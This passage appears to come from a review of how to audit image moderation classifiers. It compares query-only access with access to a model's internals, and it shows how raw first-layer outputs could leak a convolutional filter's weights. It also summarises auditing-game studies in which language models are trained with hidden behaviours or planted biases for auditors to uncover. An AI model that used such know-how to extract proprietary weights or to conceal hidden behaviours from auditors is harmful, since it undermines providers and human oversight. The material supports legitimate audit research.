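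Explaining why channel swaps defeat a classifier requires more than inspecting its layers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists which methods each level of access permits. Auditors who can only query a model can run test sets and some kinds of attack, but they need its weights or activations to study its internal mechanisms. To trace a fault to the training data, they need the data or its documentation, which access to the weights alone doesn't provide.

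Providers have reasons to refuse access to a model's internals, since the weights are valuable and an attacker could use them to compute perturbations. Even layer outputs alone can reveal weights. Each output of Open NSFW's first convolution is a weighted sum of 147 pixel values plus a constant, so someone who knows the picture needs 148 suitable patches to solve for a filter's weights and constant. A single picture supplies 12,544 patches. If a closed service with the same design returned its raw first-layer outputs for one detailed picture, it would probably reveal all 64 filters.

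Casper and colleagues propose ways to limit such leaks. An auditor could send a procedure to the provider, which would run it on its own servers and return only permitted results, which for a channel swap could be just the scores. Auditors could also work at the provider's offices under confidentiality agreements. These arrangements would make most of the diagnostic example possible for a closed service, but they depend on the provider's cooperation or a legal requirement.

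### Whether internal explanations help auditors

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only submit queries learn little about how to fix the failures they find. The main remedy left is to train the model on the problem examples, which may not address the underlying fault. Stimberg and colleagues got only limited protection from training on known obfuscations, which is consistent with this argument. But they didn't try a repair based on internal evidence, so their result doesn't show that one would have worked better.

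*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* puts more weight on queries. It argues that a meaningful audit requires access to the trained model, at least through queries, because training data or a design document can't establish how the finished model behaves. Query tests also work on any architecture, so an auditor can repeat them after a provider replaces a convolutional network with a transformer. The paper accepts that auditors often need more than query access, so the disagreement is mainly about how much access to ask for by default. Queries are clearly enough to measure an unsafe-to-safe rate, but they usually aren't enough to determine whether lost outlines or false background texture caused a miss.

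Recent experiments have tested how much internal tools help auditors, but they used language models, not image classifiers. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask an auditor, often an AI agent, to find it with and without a given tool. In *AuditBench* (2026), five tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one type of target model and made little difference on another. The best query-based tools did better than any of them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested three internal tools on models with planted biases. All three helped the auditor find a racial bias, but one, which steers the model's activations, made an age bias harder to find.

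*Pando* (2026) points out that an internal tool may seem useful in such comparisons only because it prompts the auditor to ask better questions, so a fair test gives the auditor without the tool the same query budget. When the models explained their own decisions faithfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal method. This result has little bearing on nudity detectors, because a convolutional classifier can't explain itself in words, but tests of those detectors still need a fair baseline. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to ones that arise naturally, as most failures of moderation classifiers presumably do.

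Little published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to trace a moderation classifier's misses to particular layers. The swaps in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* come close, but that paper does not study obfuscated uploads. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu and colleagues instead grouped missed pictures by similarity. An operator can use such groups to decide which pictures to collect for retraining, even if the cause inside the network remains unknown.

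An experiment could compare the two approaches. One group of auditors would get clusters of missed pictures and a fixed number of queries to the classifier. A second group would get the same, plus feature maps and channel swaps. Each group would predict which new obfuscated pictures the classifier will miss and propose a repair, which the researchers would test on obfuscations that neither group had seen.
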